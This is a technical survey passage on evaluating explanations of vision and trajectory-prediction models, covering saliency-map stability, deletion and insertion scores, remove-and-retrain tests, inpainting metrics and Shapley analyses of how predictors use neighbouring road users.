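Two frames taken a few hundredths of a second apart by a vehicle's camera look almost the same, so an engineer would expect their heatmaps to look the same too. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) measure this stability in two ways. For input-side stability, they add random noise to an image, keep the cases in which the predicted class stays the same, and compute the SSIM between the two maps. Output-side stability relates the change in the map to the change in the network's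 output scores, and is poor if the map changes a lot while the scores hardly change. Random noise is a mild test, because someone can deliberately alter a map without changing the network's prediction.

They trace instability to curvature. In a one-layer model $f(x) = H(w^{T}x)$, the gradient map is $H'(w^{T}x)\,w$, and for a slightly different image $x'$

$$\lVert \nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x) \rVert \le \sup_z |H''(z)|\;\lVert w\rVert^2\;\lVert x' - x\rVert$$

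The map can change quickly only if the slope of $H$ does. Integrated Gradients has a similar bound. Both bounds assume a smooth function, so they don't apply directly to ReLU networks, whose slope jumps.

But an unstable map can be correct. In the earlier braking example, the planner brakes for the worst hazard. Suppose the lead car requires 2.0 units of braking and the pedestrian 1.9. A gradient map highlights only the car. If the pedestrian takes a small step and requires 2.1, the braking rises by only 0.1, but the highlight moves from the car to the pedestrian. Both measures would penalize the map for this, even though the planner's reason for braking changed.

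Another planner might set its braking to $2 + 0.01\sin(1000b)$, where $b$ is the brightness of a billboard. The billboard can never change the braking by more than 0.02 units, but the gradient can swing from 10 to −10 when the brightness changes by about 0.003. The map is therefore fragile, and its changes don't reflect any meaningful change in the vehicle's behaviour.

Rerunning the planner can distinguish these cases, which the maps alone can't do. In the first case, removing the pedestrian has no effect before he steps and reduces the braking from 2.1 to 2.0 after he does. In the second case, repainting the billboard makes almost no difference in either frame.

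Bhusal and colleagues try to improve stability by changing how the network is trained. Adversarial training first alters each training image, within a small limit, in the way that most increases the network's error. The network learns to resist such changes, and its gradient maps become sparser and less sensitive to noise. But output-side stability got worse on all three of their datasets, so they added a layer that blurs the network's internal feature maps. The table shows their results for plain gradient maps, where lower instability is better.

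| Dataset | Measure | Normal training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training and smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| | Output-side instability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| | Output-side instability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | Accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| | Output-side instability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

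Smoothing recovers some of the output-side stability lost in adversarial training, though almost none on CIFAR-10, and the normal networks remain the most stable on this measure. Smoothing also further improves input-side stability, but accuracy falls by about 10 percentage points on the two easier datasets and by almost 30 on ImageNette. A steadier heatmap would not justify that loss in a pedestrian detector. The smoothed networks resist adversarial changes much better than the normal ones, which may be useful in itself. However, the new maps explain only the retrained network, not the original.

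In a position paper, *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue that whether a map looks stable also depends on the attribution method. They trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes and compared each network's maps before and after fine-tuning, using two attribution methods that both refine Grad-CAM. On 2,430 images that every network classified correctly at both stages, they measured how far the highlighted areas overlapped, with 1 meaning complete overlap.

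| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 seems to have the most stable explanations with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 with Grad-CAM++. All three networks perform the task almost equally well. Elangovan and Ting conclude that a claim of stability means little unless it names the attribution method, and they want regulatory submissions to name it. They argue that choosing the right method for the network isn't enough, because no accepted criteria for that choice exist.

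The experiment supports this conclusion, but it tests changes in the network rather than the image, so it is closer to the retraining problem described earlier. Fine-tuning altered the networks' weights and improved their performance, so the features they rely on may well have changed too. The overlap scores can't show whether LayerCAM missed a real change in InceptionV3 or Grad-CAM++ exaggerated a small one. To find out, researchers would have to cover the highlighted parts of the X-rays and check whether the two versions of the network respond differently.

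## Scoring explanations by removing parts of the image

Covering the highlighted parts of an image and rerunning the network is also the standard way to score attribution methods. Researchers proposing a new method usually support it with these scores, so much of the published evidence that one method is more faithful than another depends on how they cover those parts.

### Deletion and insertion curves

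Petsiuk and colleagues proposed the two best-known tests in the paper that introduced RISE. The deletion test removes regions from most to least important according to the map and records the network's output after each removal. If the map is faithful, the output should fall early, so a small area under the curve is good. The insertion test starts from an empty or heavily blurred image and adds the regions in the same order, so the output should rise early and a large area is good.

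A ranking of regions implies that removing the top ones will change the output more than removing others. Running the network shows whether it does, so neither test requires a known correct map.

Suppose a network outputs the probability that the vehicle should stop. The image has four equal regions: a red traffic light, the brake lights of the car ahead, a stop line and the sky. With made-up outputs, three maps score as follows:

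| Order of importance | Output as regions are removed | Deletion area | Output as regions are added | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brake lights, traffic light, stop line, sky | 0.9, 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.24 | 0, 0.1, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.56 |
| traffic light, brake lights, stop line, sky | 0.9, 0.7, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.31 | 0, 0.4, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.64 |
| sky, stop line, brake lights, traffic light | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, 0 | 0.64 | 0, 0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.31 |

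Each step covers a quarter of the image, so it contributes a quarter of the average of the outputs before and after it. For the top-left curve, the total is ¼(0.65 + 0.25 + 0.05 + 0) ≈ 0.24.

The map that ranks the sky first scores worst on both tests, as it should. The brake-light map scores best on deletion because removing the brake lights lowers the output most, but the traffic-light map scores best on insertion because the traffic light has the largest effect on its own. Removing the traffic light matters less because brake lights at a stop line are nearly enough to make the network stop.

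Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of three common measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency test whether the highlighted parts are, respectively, necessary and sufficient for the output, in the senses defined earlier. Infidelity compares the sizes of the attributions with the sizes of the changes they predict. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the word "faithfulness" leaves open what an explanation is supposed to show about the model, so anyone who picks a score has to justify it by the intended use. For example, someone who wants to know whether the vehicle would have stopped without the traffic light needs a deletion score.

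Deletion and insertion use only the order of the regions, so they can't check whether one region should get twice the attribution of another. A single area under the curve also means little, because the best achievable area depends on the network and the image. With four regions, a researcher could find the best area by trying all 24 orders, but with hundreds of patches there are too many orders to try. The scores can therefore compare maps of the same output, but they can't show that any one map is accurate.

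For object detectors, Petsiuk and colleagues track D-RISE's similarity score, which measures how well the detector still finds the original box. A planned speed is harder to score because removing a pedestrian may raise the speed while removing a green light may lower it, so the researcher has to decide which changes should improve the map's score.

### Images unlike anything in the training data

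The main objection to these tests is that the network was never trained on street scenes with black rectangles in them, so its output may fall because the image is strange, even if the covered region did not matter. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed a version of this problem. If the first region added to a plain canvas is oval, a classifier may label it a balloon. They therefore used a blurred canvas for insertion. For deletion they kept a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred region contains from its surroundings.

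*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) showed how large the effect can be. Its classifier recognised 76.68% of ImageNet photographs, but only 0.5% after a random 90% of the pixels were replaced with the average colour. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels evidently still contained most of the information, and missing information caused only about 13 of the 76 percentage points lost.

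Deletion affects some maps more than others. Deleting scattered pixels leaves speckle across the whole image, while deleting one compact block leaves the rest intact, so a method with scattered maps may score well simply because it does more damage. Insertion has a different bias. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that sharper maps did better on deletion and more spread-out maps did better on insertion. The paper favors deletion because its first steps stay close to the real image, whereas insertion starts from a black one.

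### Retraining, imputation and inpainting

Hooker and colleagues address this problem with ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It removes the pixels ranked most important from every training and test image, fills the gaps, trains new networks on the modified training images, and measures how far accuracy falls. Because the new networks are trained on images with filled-in pixels, accuracy should no longer fall just because the filling is unfamiliar.

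Hooker and colleagues checked this on artificial data in which only 4 of 16 inputs were informative, using the worst possible ranking, which placed those 4 last. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the ranking look good. When the model was retrained, accuracy held until 75% of the inputs were gone, leaving only the informative ones. On three collections of photographs, again with retraining, the maps from plain gradients, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better than random rankings. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine maps from noisy copies of the image, did much better.

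ROAR tests a different model from the one being explained. Suppose a planner relies entirely on brake lights, and a map correctly highlights them. If a researcher removes the brake lights from the training images, the new planner may learn to use the closing gap instead. Accuracy then hardly falls, and the faithful map scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of model and the problem of redundant inputs. They reasonably argue that a fall in accuracy is still good evidence that the removed pixels mattered to the original network. The absence of a fall, however, proves little. As *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) points out, ROAR also concerns the inputs that matter for a model's accuracy, not for any specific prediction. It therefore can't score the heatmap of a single crash.

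Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another flaw. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map highlights the object, and removing it leaves a grey patch on the same side. The retrained network can read the answer from the patch, so accuracy stays high and the good map looks bad. In terms of mutual information $I$, the amount that one variable reveals about another,

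$$I(x';C) = I(x';C\,|\,M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C\,|\,x')$$

Here $C$ is the class, $M$ is the mask that marks the removed pixels, and $x'$ is the image after filling. The left side limits the accuracy a retrained network can reach. Researchers want to measure $I(x';C\,|\,M)$, the information in the remaining pixel values. The term $I(M;C)$ is the information that the mask's shape gives about the class. $I(M;C\,|\,x')$ offsets this leak only if the mask is hard to recognise in the filled image. If the removed pixels have an unmistakable colour, $I(M;C\,|\,x')$ is zero and the left side includes all of $I(M;C)$.

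Rong and colleagues' method, ROAD, hides the mask by filling each removed pixel from its neighbours and adding some noise. This made their rankings of explanation methods much more consistent between removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first. Retraining no longer changed the results much, so they dropped it. This saved up to 99% of the computation and let them test the original network again. But filling from neighbouring pixels works well only for small gaps. If the removed region is a whole truck, the result is a smooth blur that wouldn't appear in a real camera image.

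Researchers still haven't agreed on what to fill the removed parts of an image with. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports deletion scores using the average colour alongside ROAD scores in both removal orders, so readers can see whether the two disagree. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, average-colour and blurred fillings, which hides any differences between them.

Generative inpainting fills the removed region with realistic content. In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) remove the 10% to 50% of pixels that a saliency map ranks highest and use the image generator Stable Diffusion to paint in the classifier's second choice of class. The map gets credit only if the classifier switches to that class. SmoothGrad ranked first on all three convolutional networks when pixels were deleted, blurred or filled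 with the average colour, but Grad-CAM or FullGrad (another gradient method) ranked first with inpainting.

Inpainting also distinguished real maps from random ones more clearly on those networks. On VGG, for example, the average gap was 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.42 for blurring, 0.18 for deletion and 0.10 for average-colour filling. On a vision transformer, inpainting was no better than blurring.

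The improvement has several drawbacks. Painting in a new object adds evidence as well as removing it, so the classifier may change its prediction even if the original region mattered little. Cohen and colleagues stop at 50% because beyond that the generator often just adds a second object. Their score also includes a weight calculated from the attribution method's own maps, so it depends partly on the method it is meant to judge. For two of the classifiers, the generator could reliably draw only 661 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. In a user study, the 22 participants strongly preferred the maps that ranked highest under inpainting, which is evidence that those maps are plausible but not that they are faithful.

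A generator also fills gaps with what it has learned is likely, and it may alter the image outside the mask. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) addressed this by repeating its experiments with a second, very different generator, and its main finding still held. Inpainting is unusable for some tasks. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) studies networks that recognise AI-generated pictures, and inpainting would add the traces these networks detect. The intervention experiments below include inpainted driving scenes.

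### How far the scores agree

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020) ran an early test of the scores themselves in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. They used several scores to compare four attribution methods and an edge detector that ignores the network, all on one small image classifier. When they removed the most relevant pixels first, gradient × input (the gradient multiplied by the pixel value) scored best if they replaced those pixels with the average colour, and SHAP scored best if they used random colours.

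When Tomsett and colleagues removed the least relevant pixels first, the ranking reversed, and the edge detector scored best. They explain that an edge detector gives low scores to large areas of uniform colour, and that painting those areas with the average colour destroys little information. Removing the least relevant pixels first produces the same images as the insertion test, in reverse order, if both tests use the same filling.

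They also checked whether the scores ranked the methods in the same order on each of 10,000 test images. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures this agreement, is 1 if the order is always the same and 0 if it is random, and researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, whose consistently low rank had raised it. So the method with the best average score may still produce a worse map than another method for a particular image.

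A recent case study reports how much each choice matters. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, used a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. It was right on 57% of the 116 test scans. They removed patches in steps of 5% and compared four replacements: an extreme black, an extreme white, the lowest intensity in the scan, and attention masking, which stops the transformer from using a patch at all. These are some of the deletion areas, where lower is better:

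| Method | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

(Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-SAM combine attention weights with gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients.)

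With black patches, Grad-CAM beats a random order by only 0.008, and HiResCAM is slightly worse than random. With attention masking, Grad-CAM beats random by 0.176, so the same maps that looked almost worthless with black patches look clearly informative.

Among the methods in the table, only the top two change places depending on what replaces the removed parts of the image, and those two differ by at most 0.01, well within the margins of error. Poolpol and colleagues nevertheless conclude that rankings depend strongly on the replacement. The replacement mainly determined whether the test could distinguish real maps from random ones.

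The choice of target class had a larger effect on the ranking. Grad-CAM explains one class at a time, whereas a plain attention map is the same for every class. To compare them on equal terms, Poolpol and colleagues averaged the gradient-based maps over the three classes. With attention masking, averaging raised Grad-CAM's deletion area from 0.336 to 0.475 and moved it from joint first to last of the seven methods. Its insertion area fell from 0.637 to 0.528, close to the 0.505 for a random order. Gradient Attention Rollout's deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.409, while Grad-SAM's improved slightly from 0.412 to 0.403 and ranked first, ahead of plain last-layer attention at 0.407.

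Much of Grad-CAM's advantage seems to come from being given a class to explain, although the averaged versions also differ in using absolute gradients, where the originals discard negative values. Comparing a planner's attention map with a gradient map of its braking would have the same problem, because only the gradient map is computed for a specific output.

The length of the curve mattered less. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM tied over the whole curve, but scored 0.110 and 0.117, respectively, over the first 30% of removals. Poolpol and colleagues say the size of the removed regions can also affect a score, but they kept it fixed, so their study does not show how much it matters.

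### Scores for driving models

Some explanations of driving models highlight pixels and others highlight whole objects, which makes them hard to compare. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of End-to-End Driving Model Explanations for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues (2024) propose masking the same amount of the image for both. If the three most important objects take up 23% of an image, the test compares masking those objects with masking the most important 23% of pixels.

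They tried this on three small end-to-end models that predict from two video frames whether the vehicle can accelerate, steer left or steer right. The score is the area under a curve that plots how similar the predictions before and after masking are against the share of the image masked, so lower is better. The curve stops at 60% of the image because the objects never cover more than that.

| Model | Objects | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients | Plain gradient |
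|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN-18 | 30.94 | 41.10 | 32.01 | 44.27 |
| LRCN-50 | 40.01 | 47.30 | 42.18 | 46.37 |
| 3D-CNN | 33.41 | 38.64 | 38.97 | 39.37 |

The object-level method has the best score in every comparison, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that it is more faithful. But it calculates an object's importance by covering the object and measuring how the prediction changes, which is nearly what the test does. They acknowledge this resemblance and treat it as the reason for the method's high fidelity. It could equally be a reason to distrust the comparison, because a method that optimises for the test will do well on it whether or not the test is sound. Removing the same area also doesn't do the same damage, since a covered car is gone while a car with scattered pixels missing may still be recognisable. The scores are more useful for ranking the three pixel-level methods, although Integrated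 Gradients is best on two models and Grad-CAM on the third, where the gap is only 0.33.

In *Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction*, Zhu, Wulff and colleagues (2024) tested attention-based maps of a vision transformer that predicts whether a car can move forward, slow down, turn left or turn right. They took 1,000 random images from the test set of BDD-OIA, a collection of complicated street scenes, and masked up to 20% of each image, starting with the patches ranked highest by the map. They masked patches in three ways: by filling them with the average colour, by setting their internal representations to zero, and by attention masking. The scores below sum the accuracy over the masking levels, and lower is better.

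| Method | Average colour | Zeroed representation | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 672.95 | 680.97 | 711.05 |
| AttGrad | 669.80 | 666.00 | 672.55 |
| AttIN | 661.15 | 658.38 | 652.80 |
| GenericAtt | 654.52 | 652.55 | 653.22 |
| AttIG | 651.65 | 653.10 | 656.40 |
| SNNA (their method) | 644.45 | 643.02 | 649.67 |

Raw attention is last and SNNA first in every column, but the order between them depends on the replacement. AttIN is fourth with average-colour filling and second with attention masking, while AttIG moves from second to fourth. SNNA's lead also shrinks from about 7 points to about 3, or half a percent of the score.

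The table has no random-order baseline, so it can rank the six methods but can't show how much better than chance any of them is. It also measures accuracy against human labels, so when masking a region corrects a wrong prediction, the map that highlighted the region gets a worse score even though the region influenced the model. Zhu and colleagues say that assessing such explanations fairly is still an open problem.

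Both studies use models that choose among a few actions. The evidence on planning errors below includes removal scores for six-camera planners, which output whole trajectories.

### Overlap with annotated objects

Localisation scores avoid the strange images created by removing parts, because they compare the map with boxes or outlines that people have drawn. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its brightest point lies inside the box. These scores measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, because a faithful map can score badly if the network uses context outside the box, as in the earlier example of a car recognised partly by the road.

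Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, may have found a real case of this in brain scans. They divided the share of a map's brightness inside the tumour by the tumour's share of the image, so that a uniform map scores 1. The median score was 4.20 for meningiomas, which have sharp margins, and 1.73 for gliomas, which were only slightly smaller on average. Gliomas spread into the surrounding tissue, and the classifier may be using swelling outside the annotated outline. If so, a faithful map would score too low. They suggested this explanation but did not test it.

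Maps can also score well without describing the network. LayerCAM did best at the pointing game among the existing methods in the same study, hitting on 31% of the scans. But when Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues randomised the classifier's final layer, LayerCAM's new maps still had a correlation of 0.92 with the originals. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) reports methods that hit the object 79% to 91% of the time, although their attributions had almost no correlation with the effect of removing pixels. These methods traced the outlines of objects, much as an edge detector would.

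A low score may reflect only the map's low resolution. Pituitary tumours were on average smaller than one cell of the network's last layer, and Grad-CAM's brightest point fell inside them in only 1.3% of cases.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' own method has two versions, which the localisation and deletion scores rank in opposite order. The version that combines two layers hit the tumour in 43% of scans, against 26% for the single-layer version, but its deletion area was worse, at 0.510 against 0.453. The researchers attribute the worse score to the deletion test, since removing tissue from a brain scan creates very unnatural images. That may be right, but the results would look the same if the two-layer version were better at finding tumours and worse at describing the network.

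## Shapley studies of trajectory prediction

Trajectory predictors take a list of road users as input, so researchers can remove a car by deleting it from the list. This largely avoids a problem with photographs, where covering a car leaves a hole that no camera would record. A street with most of its traffic deleted is still a valid scene, though it may be unlike the training data. Several groups have used Shapley values to study how predictors use the other road users in a scene, and their conclusions differ.

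### Road users as players

The players in these studies are usually the target's neighbours, meaning the other road users in the scene. Sometimes the target's own past path is a player too. Most of the studies share out the error of the forecast rather than the forecast itself, so the value function is

$$v(S) = L\big(f(x_S),\,y\big)$$

Here $f(x_S)$ is the forecast when the network receives only the players in $S$, $y$ is the path the target actually took, and $L$ measures the error.

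Suppose a model predicts that a target car will travel 40 metres in the next three seconds when given no neighbours, and 34 metres when given a slower car in front. With only one player, the Shapley value is just the difference, so the slower car's share of the predicted distance is −6 metres. If the target then travels 32 metres, the error falls from 8 metres to 2, and the slower car's share of the error is also −6 metres. But if the target overtakes and travels 42 metres, the error rises from 2 metres to 8 and the share is +6 metres, even though the slower car had the same effect on the prediction in both cases.

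A neighbour's share of the error therefore depends on what happened next as well as on the network. Researchers can calculate it only afterwards, from a recording, so a vehicle can't use it while driving. The advantage of attributing the error is that it is a single number even when the forecast consists of several paths.

The usual measure is average displacement error, the mean distance in metres between a predicted and a recorded trajectory. When a network outputs several paths, researchers often count only the closest one, which ignores the probability the network assigned to it. The negative log-likelihood takes the probabilities into account and is lower when the network assigned more probability to the path the target took.

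### Predictors that ignored their neighbours

Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You mostly walk alone*, were the first to apply attribution to trajectory prediction. They studied Trajectron++, PECNet and Social-STGCNN, leading predictors of the time, which represent a scene as a graph with edges between road users. They removed a neighbour by cutting its edge to the target, and removed the target's own past by replacing it with the path of someone standing still.

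Because the neighbours change from scene to scene, Makansi and colleagues could not average each one's value over a dataset. They took the largest neighbour value $\phi_j$ in each scene, counting a reduction in error as positive, and averaged these over the scenes:

$$\phi_{\text{social}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_j \phi_j\big]$$

If at least one neighbour usually improves the forecast, this score is clearly above zero. As a check, they added a dummy neighbour taken from another scene or another time. The dummy is unrelated to the target, so its value should be close to zero unless it happens to be in the target's path.

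The experiments used three standard datasets: ETH-UCY, which contains 1,536 pedestrians; the Stanford Drone Dataset, filmed on a university campus; and nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 twenty-second driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. On all three, the target's own past had the largest Shapley value, the social score was close to zero, and real neighbours contributed about as much as the dummy neighbour. Deleting every neighbour left Trajectron++'s error on nuScenes unchanged at 0.49 metres.

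In recordings of professional basketball, by contrast, the other players had substantial Shapley values, well above the dummy's, although a player's own past still mattered most. Deleting the other players raised Trajectron++'s error by 36%. The basketball data serve as a positive control, showing that the method can detect when a network uses neighbours.

Makansi and colleagues concluded that the predictors could not use information about neighbours on the standard benchmarks, but this may be partly because the data contain little useful information of that kind. When they retrained Trajectron++ on the pedestrian data without any neighbours, its average error stayed at 0.30 metres. *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (2019) had already given two pedestrian predictors the neighbours' true future paths, and neither predictor improved. If most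 pedestrians simply keep walking, learning about neighbours would do little to improve a network's forecasts. A Shapley value near zero shows that the network did not use a neighbour in its forecast, but the neighbour may still have influenced the target.

### Helpful and harmful neighbours

Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Super Agents and Confounders*, found that newer predictors do use their neighbours, but that this often makes their predictions worse. They estimated each neighbour's Shapley value for the negative log-likelihood by adding neighbours in random orders. They call a neighbour that lowers the error a "Super Agent" and one that raises it a "Confounding Agent". This section uses "helpful" and "harmful" instead.

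They then adapted the insertion test, adding neighbours one at a time from the most helpful to the most harmful. For QEANet, a predictor trained on nuScenes, the error falls as helpful neighbours are added, then rises as harmful ones are added, and ends only slightly below its starting point. The rise is weaker on the training scenes, which suggests overfitting.

The table gives the average displacement error of the closest predicted path, in metres. For QEANet and LAformer, this is the closest of ten.

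| Predictor | Dataset | All neighbours | Only helpful ones | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | nuScenes | 1.053 | 0.961 | 1.116 |
| LAformer | nuScenes | 0.948 | 0.882 | 1.024 |
| MTR | Waymo | 0.700 | 0.695 | 0.893 |
| EDA | Waymo | 0.673 | 0.667 | 0.841 |
| BeTop | Waymo | 0.988 | 0.912 | 1.221 |

(The Waymo Open Motion Dataset is another large collection of recorded drives. The two datasets measure error over different periods, so their rows are not comparable with each other.)

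Keeping only the helpful neighbours lowers QEANet's error by 0.092 metres, more than the 0.063 metres that all neighbours together contribute. Jost and colleagues conclude that the helpful and harmful contributions almost cancel out. That conclusion fits the two nuScenes predictors, but not MTR and EDA. Neighbours reduce the error of MTR and EDA by at least a fifth, and dropping the harmful ones reduces it by at most a further 0.006 metres. BeTop, which forecasts two road users jointly, falls in between.

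Jost and colleagues also tested whether the same neighbours are helpful every time. For each neighbour $i$, they calculated the share of $N$ runs in which its value was negative, meaning that it lowered the error:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\phi_{i,j} < 0\big]$$

Jost and colleagues ran one trained QEANet with five random seeds and found that most neighbours were either helpful in every run or harmful in every run. When they trained five QEANets from different seeds, the agreement between the networks was close to a random baseline. If a fair coin toss decided whether each network found a neighbour helpful or harmful, all five would agree on only about 1 neighbour in 16. Jost and colleagues conclude that each network learns to use the neighbours differently, even with the same architecture and data.

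### How much of the gain comes from hindsight

Jost and colleagues choose the helpful neighbours by comparing forecasts with the recorded future, then measure the error against that same future. This procedure would reduce the measured error somewhat even if the neighbours gave the network no useful information.

Suppose a forecast falls 5 metres short when the network is given no neighbours. Each of ten neighbours shifts the forecast half a metre forwards or backwards, for reasons unrelated to where the target is going. With all ten included, the shifts roughly cancel, and the forecast is still about 5 metres short. But if a researcher looks at the recording and keeps only the neighbours that shifted the forecast forwards, about five remain, and the error falls to about 2.5 metres.

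This imaginary network would produce the same U-shaped curve as QEANet. Running it again would give the same shifts, so the signs would agree across inference seeds. Retraining it would produce new random shifts, so the signs would disagree between training runs. The only QEANet result it would not reproduce is that predictions are better with all the neighbours than with none, so QEANet must get some real information from them.

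Deleting road users often lowers the prediction error by luck. In *CausalAgents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) deleted road users from Waymo scenes based on human judgements of which ones mattered. The error fell in 49.6% of scenes when they removed a few irrelevant road users, and in 42.7% even when they removed all the relevant ones. A researcher who selects deletions after seeing the results will therefore always find many that lower the error.

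The signs of the neighbours' contributions agreed across inference seeds, so the randomness in QEANet's forecasts did not decide which neighbours looked helpful. The disagreement between retrained networks must therefore come mainly from training. This is worth checking because *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) made a similar comparison on tabular data and found that retraining generally caused more disagreement on two small datasets, but SHAP's own random sampling caused more on two larger ones. Agreement across inference seeds cannot show that a neighbour's contribution was more than a chance shift in one scene.

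Researchers could test this by choosing the helpful neighbours with one trained QEANet and measuring the error with another, which would remove any gain specific to a single network. Much of the gain would probably disappear, since the neighbours that help differ so much between retrained networks. A stricter test would use some scenes to learn which kinds of neighbour tend to help, and then select neighbours in new scenes without using the recorded future. If the error in this test stayed near 0.961 metres, a vehicle could recognise harmful neighbours in advance and ignore them. If it went back to about 1.053 metres, the original gain depended on knowing the recorded future.

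The near-random agreement may also overstate the problem, because it compares only the signs of the attributions, not their sizes. A parked car 80 metres away may barely change the error, so the sign of that change hardly matters. If most neighbours are like this, five networks could disagree about most of them and still agree about the car directly ahead.

Still, it would not be surprising if the networks really did differ, given Caraker and colleagues' theorem about correlated inputs, since neighbouring cars often move together. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) also found that equally accurate models can rely on different features. Its four attribution methods did not include Shapley values, so the pattern does not seem to be specific to them.

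### Comparison with human labels

Five people labelled each twenty-second Waymo recording for CausalAgents, marking every road user whose presence would influence a human driver in the recording vehicle's place. Roelofs and colleagues told them to include doubtful cases and counted a road user as influential if even one person marked it. The labellers marked about 13% of road users, and 24% of those were marked by only one person.

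Jost and colleagues compared these labels with the Shapley values of five trained copies of MTR. The marked road users were only slightly more likely to be helpful than the random baseline, and the unmarked ones followed the baseline closely. They conclude that MTR does not prioritize the road users who matter, and call this unfaithful.

Their own deletion test suggests otherwise. They removed either the marked or the unmarked road users and measured the average absolute change in MTR's error, as a percentage of the original error. Removing the marked ones changed the error by 61.7%, while removing all the unmarked ones, which are far more numerous, changed it by only 12.7%. MTR evidently depends much more on the road users that people consider relevant. The comparison of signs doesn't show this because it counts a marked car with a large effect the same as one with almost none.

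The labels are also a poor standard for judging the signs of Shapley values. Labellers marked every road user who mattered at any point in a twenty-second recording, but a predictor works on a nine-second window, so a cyclist who matters only at the end counts as relevant in earlier windows where he makes no difference. A road user who influences the driver can also make a particular forecast worse, as the slower car did when the target overtook it. In any case, a network's agreement with human labels measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

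Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, found two further problems. First, the labels leave out indirect effects. When the first car in a queue of five brakes, the last may eventually have to brake too, but labellers were told to mark only the car directly in front. Second, labellers judged road users one at a time, whereas the tests delete all the unmarked ones together. Rahimi and colleagues simulated small crowds so that they could delete people and rerun the same scene. The target often changed its path when they deleted more than two neighbours who had each seemed irrelevant alone. Using these simulations as ground truth, they found that recent predictors already coped fairly well with the removal of irrelevant neighbours but had trouble with indirect effects.

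Deleting irrelevant road users can still make a forecast substantially worse. Roelofs and colleagues found that it changed their predictors' error by 25% to 38% on average, counting both increases and decreases. Some networks seemed to infer the road's location from parked cars, and they predicted turns in the middle of a straight road once those cars were removed. Emptied scenes may also have been rare in the training data.

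In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) removed the unmarked road users from the most crowded 15% of scenes, which they had kept out of training. Four predictors had 23% to 35% higher error on these edited scenes than on ordinary ones. A simple predictor that takes no neighbours as input also did 6% worse, so these scenes are somewhat harder even without the removals.

A Shapley calculation averages over many scenes with neighbours removed. A neighbour may therefore get a large value because its presence makes the scene more like those the network was trained on, and not because of anything it does.

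### Filtering the neighbours

Jost and colleagues tried to reduce the harm with a conditional information bottleneck, an extra module that compresses the network's information about neighbours before the network combines it with the rest of the scene. The module's training objective is to minimise

$$-I(Y;T\,|\,X_2) + \beta\,I(X_1;T\,|\,X_2)$$

where $X_1$ is the information about the neighbours, $X_2$ the target's own past, $Y$ its future, and $T$ the compressed version of $X_1$. As before, $I$ is mutual information. The first term rewards $T$ for information about the future that the target's past doesn't already provide. The second penalises it for keeping anything else about the neighbours, and $\beta$ sets the balance. The method needs no human labels.

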